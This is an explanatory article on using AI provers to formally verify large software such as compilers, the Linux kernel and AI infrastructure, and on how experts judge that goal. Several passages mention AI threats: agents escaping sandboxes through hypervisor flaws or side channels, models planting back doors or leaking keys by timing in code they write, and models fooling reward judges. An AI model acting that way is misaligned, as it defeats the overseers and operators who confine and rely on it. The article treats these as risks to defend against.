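# Formal verification of AI software: the case for proving very large programs correct, and how feasible experts judge it

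## What it means to prove a program correct, and which parts of an AI system are programs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program does what a written specification requires, with a machine checking the proof. It is one of the formal methods, a term for any mathematical technique for stating what a system should do and reasoning about whether it does. In Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, Carstens and Forscey describe a spectrum that runs from light methods such as type checking to proofs that cover every possible run of a program. Many programming languages type-check every program, which catches mistakes such as adding a number to a name. Testing, the usual way of finding errors, runs a program on chosen inputs, so it can reveal defects but cannot show that none remain.

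For decades, writing proofs took so much labour that full verification was limited to research projects and a few critical systems. AI systems can now write many of these proofs. Some AI safety researchers, among them Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, argue that this makes it feasible to verify very large programs, including the software that runs AI models.

### Program, specification, proof and checker

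A verification result has four parts: a program, a specification, a proof and a proof checker. The specification is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the definition of the program to the specification. The proof checker is a small piece of software that examines each step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a project with all four parts. The program was production cryptographic code in the language Rust, which software tools translated into Lean, a language for writing proofs. Libraries of mathematical definitions supplied the specification. Two AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph, wrote proofs, and Lean's checker, the kernel, examined every one.

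Nobody had to trust Aristotle or Aleph, because a proof can be checked without trusting whatever found it. Checking takes only patience, even when finding the proof took great ingenuity, much as anyone can confirm by multiplication that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how somebody found the factors. Lecturers at MIT (2026) compare a proof to a certificate in cryptography. A person, an automated routine or an AI system can use any method to search for it, and a small trusted checker inspects the result. The design dates from the 1970s. Lawrence Paulson recounts in *50 years of proof assistants* how the Edinburgh LCF system used the type rules of its programming language to ensure that code, however elaborate or buggy, could produce a "theorem" only by applying rules of inference to axioms or earlier theorems. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies the same reasoning to language models.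 It does not matter if a model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

All this depends on the checker being sound, which means that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Kleppmann thinks it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a small checker that is itself verified. The checkers in everyday use are somewhat less reliable than that. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, describes a fix that Lean's developers issued on 28 July 2026 for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of "False" accepted, and any theorem follows from False. Lean's logic was sound, but the kernel's code failed to type-check certain parameters in certain data definitions (*postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*). A false result about the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in number theory, also got past a week-old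 copy of nanoda, a separately written checker that had a different bug.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, already advised treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the same caution as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that the user write the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof inside a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what running code can touch) and replays it through the kernel. The July bug worked even against comparator, so the remaining defence is to use several checkers written by different people, because such programs seldom share a flaw.

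The largest trial of that defence came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes is more than any human can digest. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran it through several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, plans to make such re-checking a routine command for every user. People still had to read the theorem's statement to confirm that it was the Riemann Hypothesis and not something similar. Likewise,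 a checker offers no protection for software if the AI system that wrote the proof also wrote a specification that nobody read.

### Three families of tools

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the user states a theorem and then builds the proof with commands called tactics, each of which reduces the current goal to simpler ones until no goals remain. These tools can express almost any property a mathematician could state. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, places Lean among the tools based on dependent types, where a type may mention a value, so that "a list of exactly *n* numbers" is a type. This range makes proofs laborious, because the assistant seldom finds the hard steps alone, and until recently a specialist had to supply them.

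Automated program verifiers, such as Dafny, require less of the programmer, who annotates the code with conditions that must hold before a function runs, after it runs, and on each pass through a loop. The tool turns the code and conditions into formulas and passes them to a constraint solver, which looks for values that fit the program but violate the desired property. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver establishes that none exist, the property holds. It may also run out of time without settling the question. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, describes the same procedure for neural networks. Solvers are much bigger programs than a proof assistant's kernel, and a user who accepts a solver's result without checking it is trusting all of that code. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports a misplaced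 overflow check in one popular solver that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

Model checking verifies a property by exploring every state a system can reach. The user describes the system as a set of states with permitted moves between them, and writes the property in a temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". The property might be that two processes never hold the same lock at the same time, or that every request eventually gets an answer. If the property fails, the tool prints the sequence of moves that led to the failure. This suits systems where many things happen at once and testers could never try every order of events. However, each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so forty of them may give about a trillion. Engineers therefore often check a simplified design instead of the code, which means they miss bugs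 that exist only in the code.

### A proof about the wrong machine

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. If *low* and *high* are the first and last positions still in play, the middle is (low + high) / 2, rounded down. Jon Bentley proved a version of the program correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986), and for this line the argument is short. Suppose 0 ≤ low ≤ high. Then

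2 × low ≤ low + high ≤ 2 × high,

and halving and rounding down gives low ≤ middle ≤ high. The program never looks outside the list.

Twenty years later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the line was wrong. He had written the same line in Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bentley's mathematics was right for integers of any size, which the inequality above assumes, but a standard Java integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If low and high are both 1.5 billion, their sum of 3 billion does not fit, so it wraps around to −1,294,967,296, and the "middle" of the list becomes position −647,483,648. Java then stops with an error, while in C the consequences are unpredictable.

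Computing low + (high − low) / 2 instead avoids the overflow, because high − low lies between 0 and high and the total never exceeds high. Whether a repair is correct still depends on the model of the language's arithmetic. Bloch had to replace his first suggested repair for C in 2008, after a reader pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of an overflowing signed addition undefined.

Testing every input would have been impractical. Two 32-bit inputs allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take a computer some 585 years to try at a billion per second. Testers therefore have to sample, and they choose inputs they expect to meet. Roughly half of all valid pairs overflow in this case, so random draws from the full range would have exposed the fault at once. But those pairs arise only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s.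 A verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone predicting likely inputs, because it requires a proof that low + high stays in range, and no such proof exists. Bloch concluded that one must test as well as prove. This still applies to machine-checked proofs, because a test runs on the real machine and can reveal a mistake in the model.

### What a proof takes for granted

The trusted base is everything that a proof assumes without proving. For verified software, it usually includes the hardware, the proof checker and its logic, the mathematical model of the programming language, any tools that translate the code, and the specification. Engineers can shrink the trusted base, for instance by using a compiler that has itself been proved correct, such as CompCert, but they cannot eliminate it. The Lean Language Reference lists five assumptions that remain even after the strictest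 check that Lean's developers recommend, including that the sandbox is safe and that nobody made a mistake in stating the theorem.

Some attacks use side channels, which leak information through something the proof's model leaves out, such as the time a computation takes or the power it draws. For example, a function might compare a typed password with the stored one letter by letter and stop at the first mismatch. It can be proved to give the right answer on every input, but an attacker who times the replies precisely enough learns how many of the opening letters were right. The attacker can then guess a password of eight lower-case letters one position at a time, which takes at most 208 attempts (26 × 8), whereas blind guessing could take about 209 billion (26⁸). Verifiers can bring timing into the model, for example by proving that the order of instructions never depends on the secret,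 but power use has to be modelled separately.

### How much the specification demands

Two programs can both be "formally verified" and offer very different assurance. A common minimum is memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes the kind of bug this rules out, in which an application writes too much into memory, the excess corrupts other data, and an attacker uses the damage to get in. Full functional correctness is far stronger, since it requires the right output for every permitted input. The steps below show the range between these two properties for binary search on a sorted list.

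| Specification | What it demands | A useless program that still meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Every position the program reads lies inside the list | One that loops for ever |
| Memory safety and termination | It also stops on every input | One that always answers "position 0" |
| The above, and no false hits | Any position it returns does hold the entry | One that always answers "not found" |
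| Full functional correctness | It also answers "not found" only when the entry is absent | None, though a very slow program would pass |

The same weak specification can serve many programs. One statement of memory safety applies to every program in a language, and a compiler can enforce much of it automatically. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of Rust, whose rules researchers have proved sufficient for memory safety, although nobody has verified the compiler that enforces them. A functional specification, by contrast, has to be written for each program. Secrecy does not fit neatly on the ladder, since the password function was functionally correct but still leaked secret information.

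A specification can also describe the wrong behavior. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that a proof closes the gap between program and specification but not the gap between specification and world. Fedorin thinks the second gap is hard to close by technical means, because whether a specification serves its purpose depends on things outside the computer. Kleppmann is less worried. He grants that writing a specification takes skill, but says it takes far less time than writing a proof by hand. For a sorting routine or an encryption function he is surely right. His comparison is less reassuring when people cannot say exactly what the system should do, and whether they can say this for an AI system depends greatly on which part of the system they are specifying.

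### The model, the machinery around it, and the code it writes

The trained model is a neural network whose behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large language model may have hundreds of billions of them. The code that multiplies those numbers together is conventional software, and an engineer could prove that it multiplies correctly, but the proof would hold equally for a model that gives sound medical advice and one that explains how to make a poison. The safety concern with the model is harmful behaviour, and ruling that out by proof would require a mathematical definition of harm and a method that works on a network of this size. Dolcetti and colleagues find such properties harder to define for models that generate text or images than for those that sort inputs into classes, and the networks in the field's standard verification competition have at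 most a few million weights.

Machine-learning infrastructure is the ordinary software and hardware that train, store and run a model: compilers, the code for graphics processors (GPUs), the servers that answer users' requests, networks, and hypervisors, which keep several virtual computers apart on one physical machine. An intruder may exploit a memory bug in a server to steal the model's weights. Someone who tampers with a compiler or a training program can sabotage the resulting model. An AI agent running inside a sandbox may escape through a flaw in the hypervisor that confines it. For infrastructure, engineers can at least write down the specification, for example that no virtual machine ever reads another's memory, and researchers have proved comparable statements about seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Such a proof rules out escape through faults in the code it covers, but not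 escape using a password left within the agent's reach, or theft by an employee who carries the weights out of the building. Dolcetti and colleagues complain that, although a system is only as strong as its weakest component, verification research has concentrated on models and neglected the systems around them.

AI systems also write software, some of which ends up in that same infrastructure. Models produce code faster than people can review it, and Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have humans read it. A model might also sabotage a program it was asked to write by planting a back door. A proof helps against this because it constrains the code whatever the author's intentions were, but only as far as the specification reaches. A malicious model could satisfy every written requirement and still leak a key through timing. The same tools also work on programs that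 people wrote long ago. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* urges philanthropists to pay for AI-assisted proofs about existing software, so that the software can withstand attackers who have AI systems of their own.

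## The argument for attempting very large proofs now

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving argued that people should start proofs about software far larger than any verified so far, including the compilers and operating systems that most other programs depend on. Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, is now chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems that are more capable than humans to behave as people intend. His argument has three premises: AI-assisted proofs are improving fast, people will underestimate this and choose projects that are too small, and proof favours the defender over the attacker. He also made three forecasts alongside the argument.

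### Fast progress and small ambitions

Some engineers already report that they can verify production code as fast as it is written. A presentation from the developers of Lean (2026) describes how Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, which it has rewritten in Rust. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, and the team verifies the code as its engineers wrote it, without restricting them to a subset of the language that makes proofs easier. The engineers keep adding optimisations for particular chips, and the proofs adapt. Son Ho, who works on the project, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Cryptographic code is relatively easy to verify, because its functions are short and mathematicians have already defined what they should compute. In a broader test in October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at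 a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave a reason to expect further progress. Developers train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Proofs suit this training because a checker can verify them, whereas essays and business plans need a judge, which a model can learn to fool. Irving was talking about proofs in alignment theory, but the same reasoning applies to proofs about programs. It does not apply to specifications, because a checker cannot assess whether a theorem was worth proving. Metz reports that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to do mathematics, partly because software is messier.

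The premise about small projects is a point about planning. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the largest proof an AI system can finish doubles in size every six months. A team that designs a two-year project around today's limit will finish it with tools that could have handled something sixteen times as large. Formal-methods researchers have habits that make this mistake likely. According to *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, they built their tools on the assumption that proofs are scarce, so they favoured problems that an algorithm could settle alone and feared any proof that might take more than a year of a PhD student's labour. The post argues that once proofs are cheap, "Microsoft Word is immune to ROP attacks" becomes a reasonable theorem to attempt. (In a return-oriented programming, or ROP, attack, the intruder stitches together fragments of a program's own code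 to make it do something new.)

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, also want much more verification, but they think the main shortage is in the definitions and specification languages that proofs rely on. A proof about C code needs a precise, well-tested definition of what C programs do, and they point out that no language for specifying the behaviour of C code is remotely as well established as C itself. Researchers have built such definitions for several languages and processors, but each one took a substantial group many years. They therefore recommend that engineers start with partial specifications, test the code against them, and attempt proofs later where they want more assurance. Each step is useful even if the next one never happens, whereas a single enormous proof that stalls near the end may not be. How much this matters to Irving's argument depends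 on whether AI systems can speed up writing definitions as much as they speed up proofs.

### Three forecasts for the end of 2027

Irving gives each of three proofs a probability of over 80% by the end of 2027. The first would show that clang and gcc, which compile most of the world's C and C++ code, are correct. The second would show that Linux, the kernel used in most servers and phones, has no memory errors. The third would verify one entire chip inside a major hardware company. Each prediction requires a finished proof that a checker accepts, but each could come true in a weak or a strong sense.

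| Forecast | A lenient reading | A strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| clang and gcc are correct | For one language and one type of processor, with risky optimisations switched off, compiled programs do only what the source code allows | The same for every language, processor and optimisation the compilers support |
| Linux has no memory errors | One version in one configuration, with few device drivers | The whole kernel, including drivers and hand-written assembly code |
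| One entire chip is correct | The circuit design of a small, simple chip carries out its instruction set | The same for a current commercial processor with several cores, caches and memory controllers |

The compilers matter because they can turn a correct program into an unsafe one. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a compilation error in an earlier version of Linux that might have let attackers raise their own privileges. But nobody can prove gcc correct in its present form, because it contains a contradiction. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod explain that one stage of gcc assumes that a pointer (a value that holds a memory address) also carries information about which piece of data it came from. A later stage treats pointers as plain integers, so two pointers with the same address are interchangeable. A compiler could consistently adopt either view, but each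 permits optimisations that the other forbids. The forecast can therefore only refer to a repaired gcc. A strict reading would also need a satisfactory definition of what may happen when several threads use the same memory with few rules about order, which no high-performance language yet has.

Linux is a larger program with a shorter specification. The kernel has more than 40 million lines, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI*. "Never touch memory you should not" is easy to say, but the formal version must track which part of the system owns each region of memory at each moment, because the kernel allocates memory to everything else. Part of the difficulty with the chip is scoring the result, since a company could complete the proof and never publish it, and even a published proof would cover the design and not the manufactured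 silicon.

The three forecasts are bolder together than separately. Anyone who accepts Irving's numbers should think it at least about as likely as not that all three come true within 18 months of his writing. If each has at least an 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one fails is at most 20 + 20 + 20 = 60%, so the chance that all three succeed is at least 40%, however they depend on one another. If they were independent, it would be at least 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. They probably are not independent, since all three rest on the same progress in AI, and this makes joint success more likely.

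By the same arithmetic, one failure would be unsurprising, but three would count against him. The probability of three failures would be below 1% if the forecasts were independent, and no more than 20% even if all three had to succeed or fail together.

### Local edits and redesigns

Irving chose memory errors in Linux because he thinks a few local edits can remove them. A missing bounds check, for example, needs only an extra line or two. A team could attempt the proof, find where it fails, patch the code there and carry on. He contrasts this with denial of service, where an attacker makes a system unusable without breaking into it, for example by exhausting its memory or keeping it busy. Linux programs request memory and processor time as they need them, and many parts of the kernel wait for one another. To prove that no user can deprive the others of resources, engineers would have to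 account for every shared resource in the kernel, which amounts to a redesign.

The usual names for attacks do not quite match the division between the two. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. This is a denial-of-service attack, but a single faulty line of code may cause that kind of crash. Guaranteeing that the system always has enough time and memory for everyone, however, requires a redesign.

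Some evidence suggests that small repairs can fix ordinary kernel flaws. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated pipeline that found 948 flaws in Linux through which a user could gain greater privileges, and generated a patch for each. Punto Informatico reports that within ten days developers had fixed more than 100 of them and were discussing about 300 others. Not all such flaws are memory errors, and patching one does not make the surrounding code easy to prove safe, because the safety of a line may depend on code in a dozen other files. Still, the record so far fits Irving's view of Linux better than his view of compilers. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod list gcc's two ideas of a pointer among the mismatches that are "expensive or even infeasible to fix up after the fact", and if they are right, gcc needs something closer to a redesign.

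Local edits also avoid a problem with replacing software wholesale. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* warns that the requirements of old software often survive only in email threads, bug reports and the memories of its developers, so an AI system that writes a verified replacement will not know all of them. A commenter on the post suggests avoiding this problem in Linux by making a small set of patches and proving both the security property and that the patched kernel behaves like the old one on almost all inputs. Adam Chlipala, a professor who works on formal methods, replies in the same discussion that too much haste would commit the field to "hardening rickety conventional code bases". He would rather have AI regularly regenerate code using better methods. His plan could eventually produce better software, but Irving's deadline leaves little time for it.

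Irving cautions that AI systems will have to write part of the specification for programs this large, and that a proof against a specification people have only partly read gives only partial confidence. This matters little for memory safety in Linux, where the central statement is short, but it matters a lot for a compiler, whose specification includes the meaning of an entire programming language.

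Two techniques can restore some of the lost confidence. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend writing executable specifications, so that engineers can record what the real program does in many tests and have a computer check that the specification allows it. The other technique is to join proofs together. If one team proves that Linux is memory-safe under some definition of C, and another proves that the compiler preserves the meaning of programs under the same definition, the two proofs together show that the compiled kernel is memory-safe. This combined theorem does not include the definition of C, so a mistake in that definition could make one of the two proofs impossible but could not make the conclusion false. A verified chip would extend the chain in the same way, and people would then have to read only the final theorem's statement and the description of the hardware.

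This makes Irving's three targets more valuable together than separately, provided the teams use the same definitions. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod doubt that separate projects will do so unless somebody coordinates them. The hardware description may also be hard to get. The commenter who proposed patching Linux complains that nobody has released a full machine-readable model of any hardware in production use.

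### Finding flaws and excluding them

The claim that proof favours defenders starts from an old complaint in computer security, that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a program has 1,000 exploitable flaws and its developers find and fix 990. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding each of the ten that remain, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Better tools for finding flaws do not clearly change this, because both sides can use them. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think automated discovery serves attackers at least as well as defenders. A proof, however, excludes a whole class of flaws at once. If the theorem is true of the real system, an attacker cannot find a counterexample, however much computing power they have.

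Events in 2026 made this comparison urgent. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, Anthropic's April announcement described a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* recounts that Mythos Preview also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, and that Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to the model. By late May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in important software. Security was now limited by how fast people could confirm, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them.

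According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI's Linux run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws the agents found, whereas hacking competitions pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for a flaw of the same kind. The agents scanned only about 7% of the kernel.

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell the models, but outside evidence supports them. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* cites figures from Google's threat-intelligence group. According to those figures, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month more than doubled between the start of 2026 and October, and the number that attackers exploited rose similarly. More hopefully, the article quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, as saying in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true".

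If Torvalds is right and the trend continues, ordinary patching may be enough, and the case for a giant proof weakens. But a fall in reports could mean either that few flaws remain or that current models have found all they can. OpenAI says stronger models find more, and Punto Informatico reports that an earlier OpenAI model found just 24 Linux flaws in June. Only a proof can distinguish the two cases, and only for the kinds of flaw it covers.

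That limit is the main reason to qualify the claim about defenders, because attackers can move to whatever the proof's model omits. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod expect that if engineers eliminated memory errors tomorrow, problems at higher and lower levels would quickly replace them. Attacks would probably still become harder, because memory errors are among the most useful flaws to an intruder, but nobody has measured how much harder.

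*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* goes further and calls offence "logically and structurally easier than defense". Much of its evidence concerns the people who run software. Medical device makers need regulators' approval for updates, some operators cannot tolerate the downtime a patch requires, and some military equipment must stay compatible with devices from other vendors. A verified Linux kernel would not protect a hospital scanner that still runs the old one. This is a strong objection to the idea that proofs will secure the world quickly, but a weaker one to Irving's choice of targets, because cloud companies and AI developers control their own servers and can replace a kernel much sooner than a hospital can.

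### Subversion resistance

Advocates also argue that a proof can block attacks nobody thought of, including ones its specification doesn't mention. People who work on formal methods have known this argument for years, notably from discussions of the verified kernel seL4. For example, an internet-connected thermostat might have a proof that it never sets the heating above 30 °C. If an attacker could send it a message that made it run code of the attacker's choice, that code could set the heating to 40 °C and break the specification. The proof rules out every run that breaks the specification, so no such message can exist. The engineers did not have to list the ways of injecting code, or even know them.

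For this argument to work, the specification only has to forbid something that the attacker's code could otherwise do. This is an advantage if the attacker might be an AI system that invents techniques no human has seen. However, the proof must cover the code as the machine runs it. A proof about an idealised program, in which data can never spill into neighbouring memory, would miss the faults that let attackers inject code.

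The conclusion is also limited by the specification, which must constrain every output that matters, such as network traffic, before subversion resistance protects the whole device. An attacker who captured only the thermostat's network code, with no access to the heating, could use the device to send spam without breaking the 30 °C rule. A different fault might let an intruder choose any temperature below 30 °C and freeze the pipes. The argument also covers only attackers who take over a program against its design. If the program's job is to carry out whatever action a trained model selects, carrying out a harmful action is not subversion.

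For reasons like these, many people who want more verification describe it as one layer of defence among several. On this view, a verified component can be free of one kind of vulnerability while the system around it still has many, so operators should keep their monitoring, access controls and staff checks. Some who hold this view expect that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape even a verified sandbox, probably through a side channel. They still want the sandbox because escape would take longer and require rarer methods, giving the other layers more chances to catch it. This is a weaker claim than a mathematical guarantee of security, but it fits the evidence better, and Irving's programme does not depend on the stronger one. Using proof to remove memory errors from Linux would be valuable even if every other kind of attack still worked.

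### Verified software and work on alignment

The objection that matters most to AI safety researchers is that none of this makes an AI system behave well. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomed the idea of using AI to build verified tools but said it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". He maintains a widely used testing library and says he likes formal verification. He was criticizing papers that he thinks claim too much, including the proposals known as Guaranteed Safe AI.

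He gave two reasons why verified tools could not replace generally capable AI. First, hand-specified software will not beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies will keep building learned systems and somebody will have to manage the risks. Second, a user can easily turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, having it express the answer as commands for a robot, and running this in a loop.

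Advocates of large proofs mostly accept this. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* disclaims any general solution to AI safety and proposes formal methods only as a defense against the short-term growth in AI-assisted hacking. Irving, who now works on alignment, told 80,000 Hours that the methods AI companies rely on might work but look "very dicey", and that the scenario he considers most likely is superintelligence arriving within two or three years. He also thinks the world should already be slowing AI development, which would require agreement among a handful of company heads and national leaders. Any government can begin defensive cybersecurity work without such an agreement.

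The two kinds of work could still compete for people and money. In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono (2025) expects automation to make up for the shortage of verification specialists, in which case large proofs would use computing power more than researchers' time. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod estimate that the missing definitions and tools would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a tiny fraction of what the industry spends on AI. Their more serious warning is that companies now hire so many experts in semantics and verification that universities can hardly keep anyone to train the next generation.

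Irving told 80,000 Hours that if superintelligence arrives and goes well, software will broadly have no bugs, which explains why he wants the proofs soon. Proofs about Linux and gcc would matter mainly in the years before that, while people are still working on alignment and the computers that hold the most capable models run software that other models can break into.

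## What formal-methods experts said when surveyed

Irving's forecasts are one person's judgement, but he also wrote a survey of formal-methods experts, *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure*, with Sarma, Steratore and Bhatt. RAND, an American research organisation, published it in June 2026. Society Speaks, a public discussion site, describes the study in one sentence on a 2026 page of the same name, saying that its authors determine whether formal methods "could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs". The description includes neither the experts' ratings nor the study's conclusions, so it is no evidence for or against Irving's optimism. Because Irving co-wrote the survey, it is also not a fully independent check on his argument, although the respondents answered for themselves.

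The question in that description is looser than Irving's forecasts, which name particular programs and a deadline. An expert could consistently expect formal methods to do a lot for AI infrastructure and expect nobody to prove Linux free of memory errors by the end of 2027. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, for example, proposes data centres that run AI models behind one-way data links, with formally verified protocols between their separate zones. The design uses a minimum of purpose-built features, and RAND thinks operators could build such centres today with established technology if they accepted fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Believing in that plan takes much less confidence in AI provers than believing in a proof about the Linux kernel, which has 40 million lines and was not designed to be verified.

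### Surveys of the formal-methods community

The best-known survey of the field's leading figures predates AI systems that can write proofs about production code. In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel and colleagues (2020) asked 130 experts 30 questions about the past, present and future of formal methods in research, industry and education. They chose internationally renowned scientists who had played a big role in the field. The survey marked an anniversary of FMICS, a conference series on formal methods for critical industrial systems.

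A group like this knows what researchers have tried and why projects stalled. But people seldom become renowned in a field they have given up on, and the list would not have included an engineering manager who bought a verification tool and abandoned it a year later. The survey can therefore show what the field's leaders believe and where they disagree, but it is a poor guide to what the software industry as a whole would pay for.

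A separate online survey of formal-methods use, by its own account the largest of its kind at the time, drew 216 responses. It distinguished people who intended to use formal methods more from those who intended to use them less, and found that scalability, skills and education were among the main obstacles. Its findings closely matched observations Austin and Parkin published in 1993. The obstacles are probably more informative than the intentions, because intending to use a method is easier than using it.

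Of these obstacles, AI-assisted proof would most directly ease the lack of skills, because a team that can use a machine to write proofs needs fewer people who can write them. It may also help with scalability, if the tools keep working as programs grow. It would do less to reduce the need for education, since somebody still has to understand a specification well enough to notice that it is wrong.

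More recent discussions suggest that researchers welcome AI provers but have not settled what else AI should do. *NSF Breakout Summary* (2025) reports that several groups were interested in using AI to write proofs and to repair proofs that break when a program changes. They also discussed using it to help automated solvers and to teach formal methods to students. One group raised the possibility of having AI analyse code, but noted that its members did not fully agree.

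Several groups also wanted AI to generate specifications. This would save a lot of labour, but specifications are the one part of the work that a proof checker cannot check. The groups also complained that they lacked good benchmarks. Without shared tests, experts asked how well AI provers handle real code have to answer largely from personal experience, and two experts may disagree simply because they tried different tools on different programs.

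### Important research and tractable research

In surveys, AI security researchers compare verification with other uses of their time. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), an agenda, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that AI agents may act in ways people cannot fully monitor and may attack the systems they run in. It is more tentative about feasibility, saying that AI coding agents "may" make verification cheaper and more widely applicable.

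It also says that verification guarantees that systems "behave exactly as intended", which overlooks the gap between a specification and what people intended. That gap is small for a specification that two virtual machines stay separate, but very large for one that describes how an AI agent should behave.

Some surveys ask about both importance and tractability because experts can think a research area is important but unlikely to succeed. For *Expert Survey* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked 53 specialists to rate parts of a list of 105 research areas in AI reliability and security. Each area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, up to a maximum of 25. Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do ranked first, and six of the ten most promising areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. *Expert Survey* reports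 a strong preference for practical evaluation and monitoring over theoretical work.

Multiplying the two averages hides why an area scored low. An area rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability scores 10, slightly less than the 10.5 for an area rated 3.5 and 3. A funder who thinks AI provers have made proofs much easier since the survey has reason to raise the first area's tractability but not its importance, which requires the separate ratings.

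The ranking also depends on very few people, because each expert rated only part of the list. Nine people rated the oversight and monitoring of AI agents, which averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, giving a promise of 19.70. Only four rated tests of AI systems' hacking abilities, which averaged 4.50 and 4.25, giving 19.13. If one of those four had rated tractability one point higher, its average would have been 4.50 and the promise 4.50 × 4.50 = 20.25, enough to pass both agent oversight and the next area up, which scored 20.19. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, though the survey's broad pattern is still useful.

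### How much weight expert opinion can bear

Even if every surveyed expert agreed, much of Irving's case would remain open. Suppose 15 of 20 experts call a proof feasible. If the 20 were a random sample of all experts, the true share who agree could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. But survey samples are seldom random, because survey authors invite people they know or admire, and some of those people decline. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, and no formula can calculate it. The share of experts who call a proof feasible is also different from the probability that somebody will finish it, since all 20 might think it feasible but expect it to take ten years.

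Experts also have a stake in their own field. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who works on verification, told Metz, "It is possible to do something that was not possible before." He knows the field well, but he is also co-chief executive of &Truth, a start-up building AI systems to verify software. Metz reports that experts need years to verify software by hand and that companies like Barrett's hope to do it in hours or days. But an expert who has spent years on a single proof knows how many difficulties appear late, and may be slow to believe that a machine will overcome them.

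Some expert judgements go out of date faster than others. People who answered RAND's questions before June 2026 could not have known about Anthropic's October results on 123 open-source libraries, or the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced that autumn. Their estimates of the labour a proof requires may already be too high. Their views on specifications should last longer, because improving a prover does not help anyone decide what a program should do. The same is true of their views on missing definitions of programming languages and hardware, at least until AI systems can write those reliably too. The labour of proof is therefore a weaker reason to doubt Irving than the lack of an adequate definition of what gcc should do.

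Forecasters would learn more from an attempt to verify deployed code than from another survey of experts. Galois' *High Voltage* describes one such attempt, a project with RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology. It targets the Linux code for the WireGuard handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up an encrypted connection between two computers. The team will try to prove that this code is memory-safe and follows the protocol's specification, on a schedule too short for traditional methods. If the team fails, it plans to document exactly where the tools, the methods or the AI fell short.

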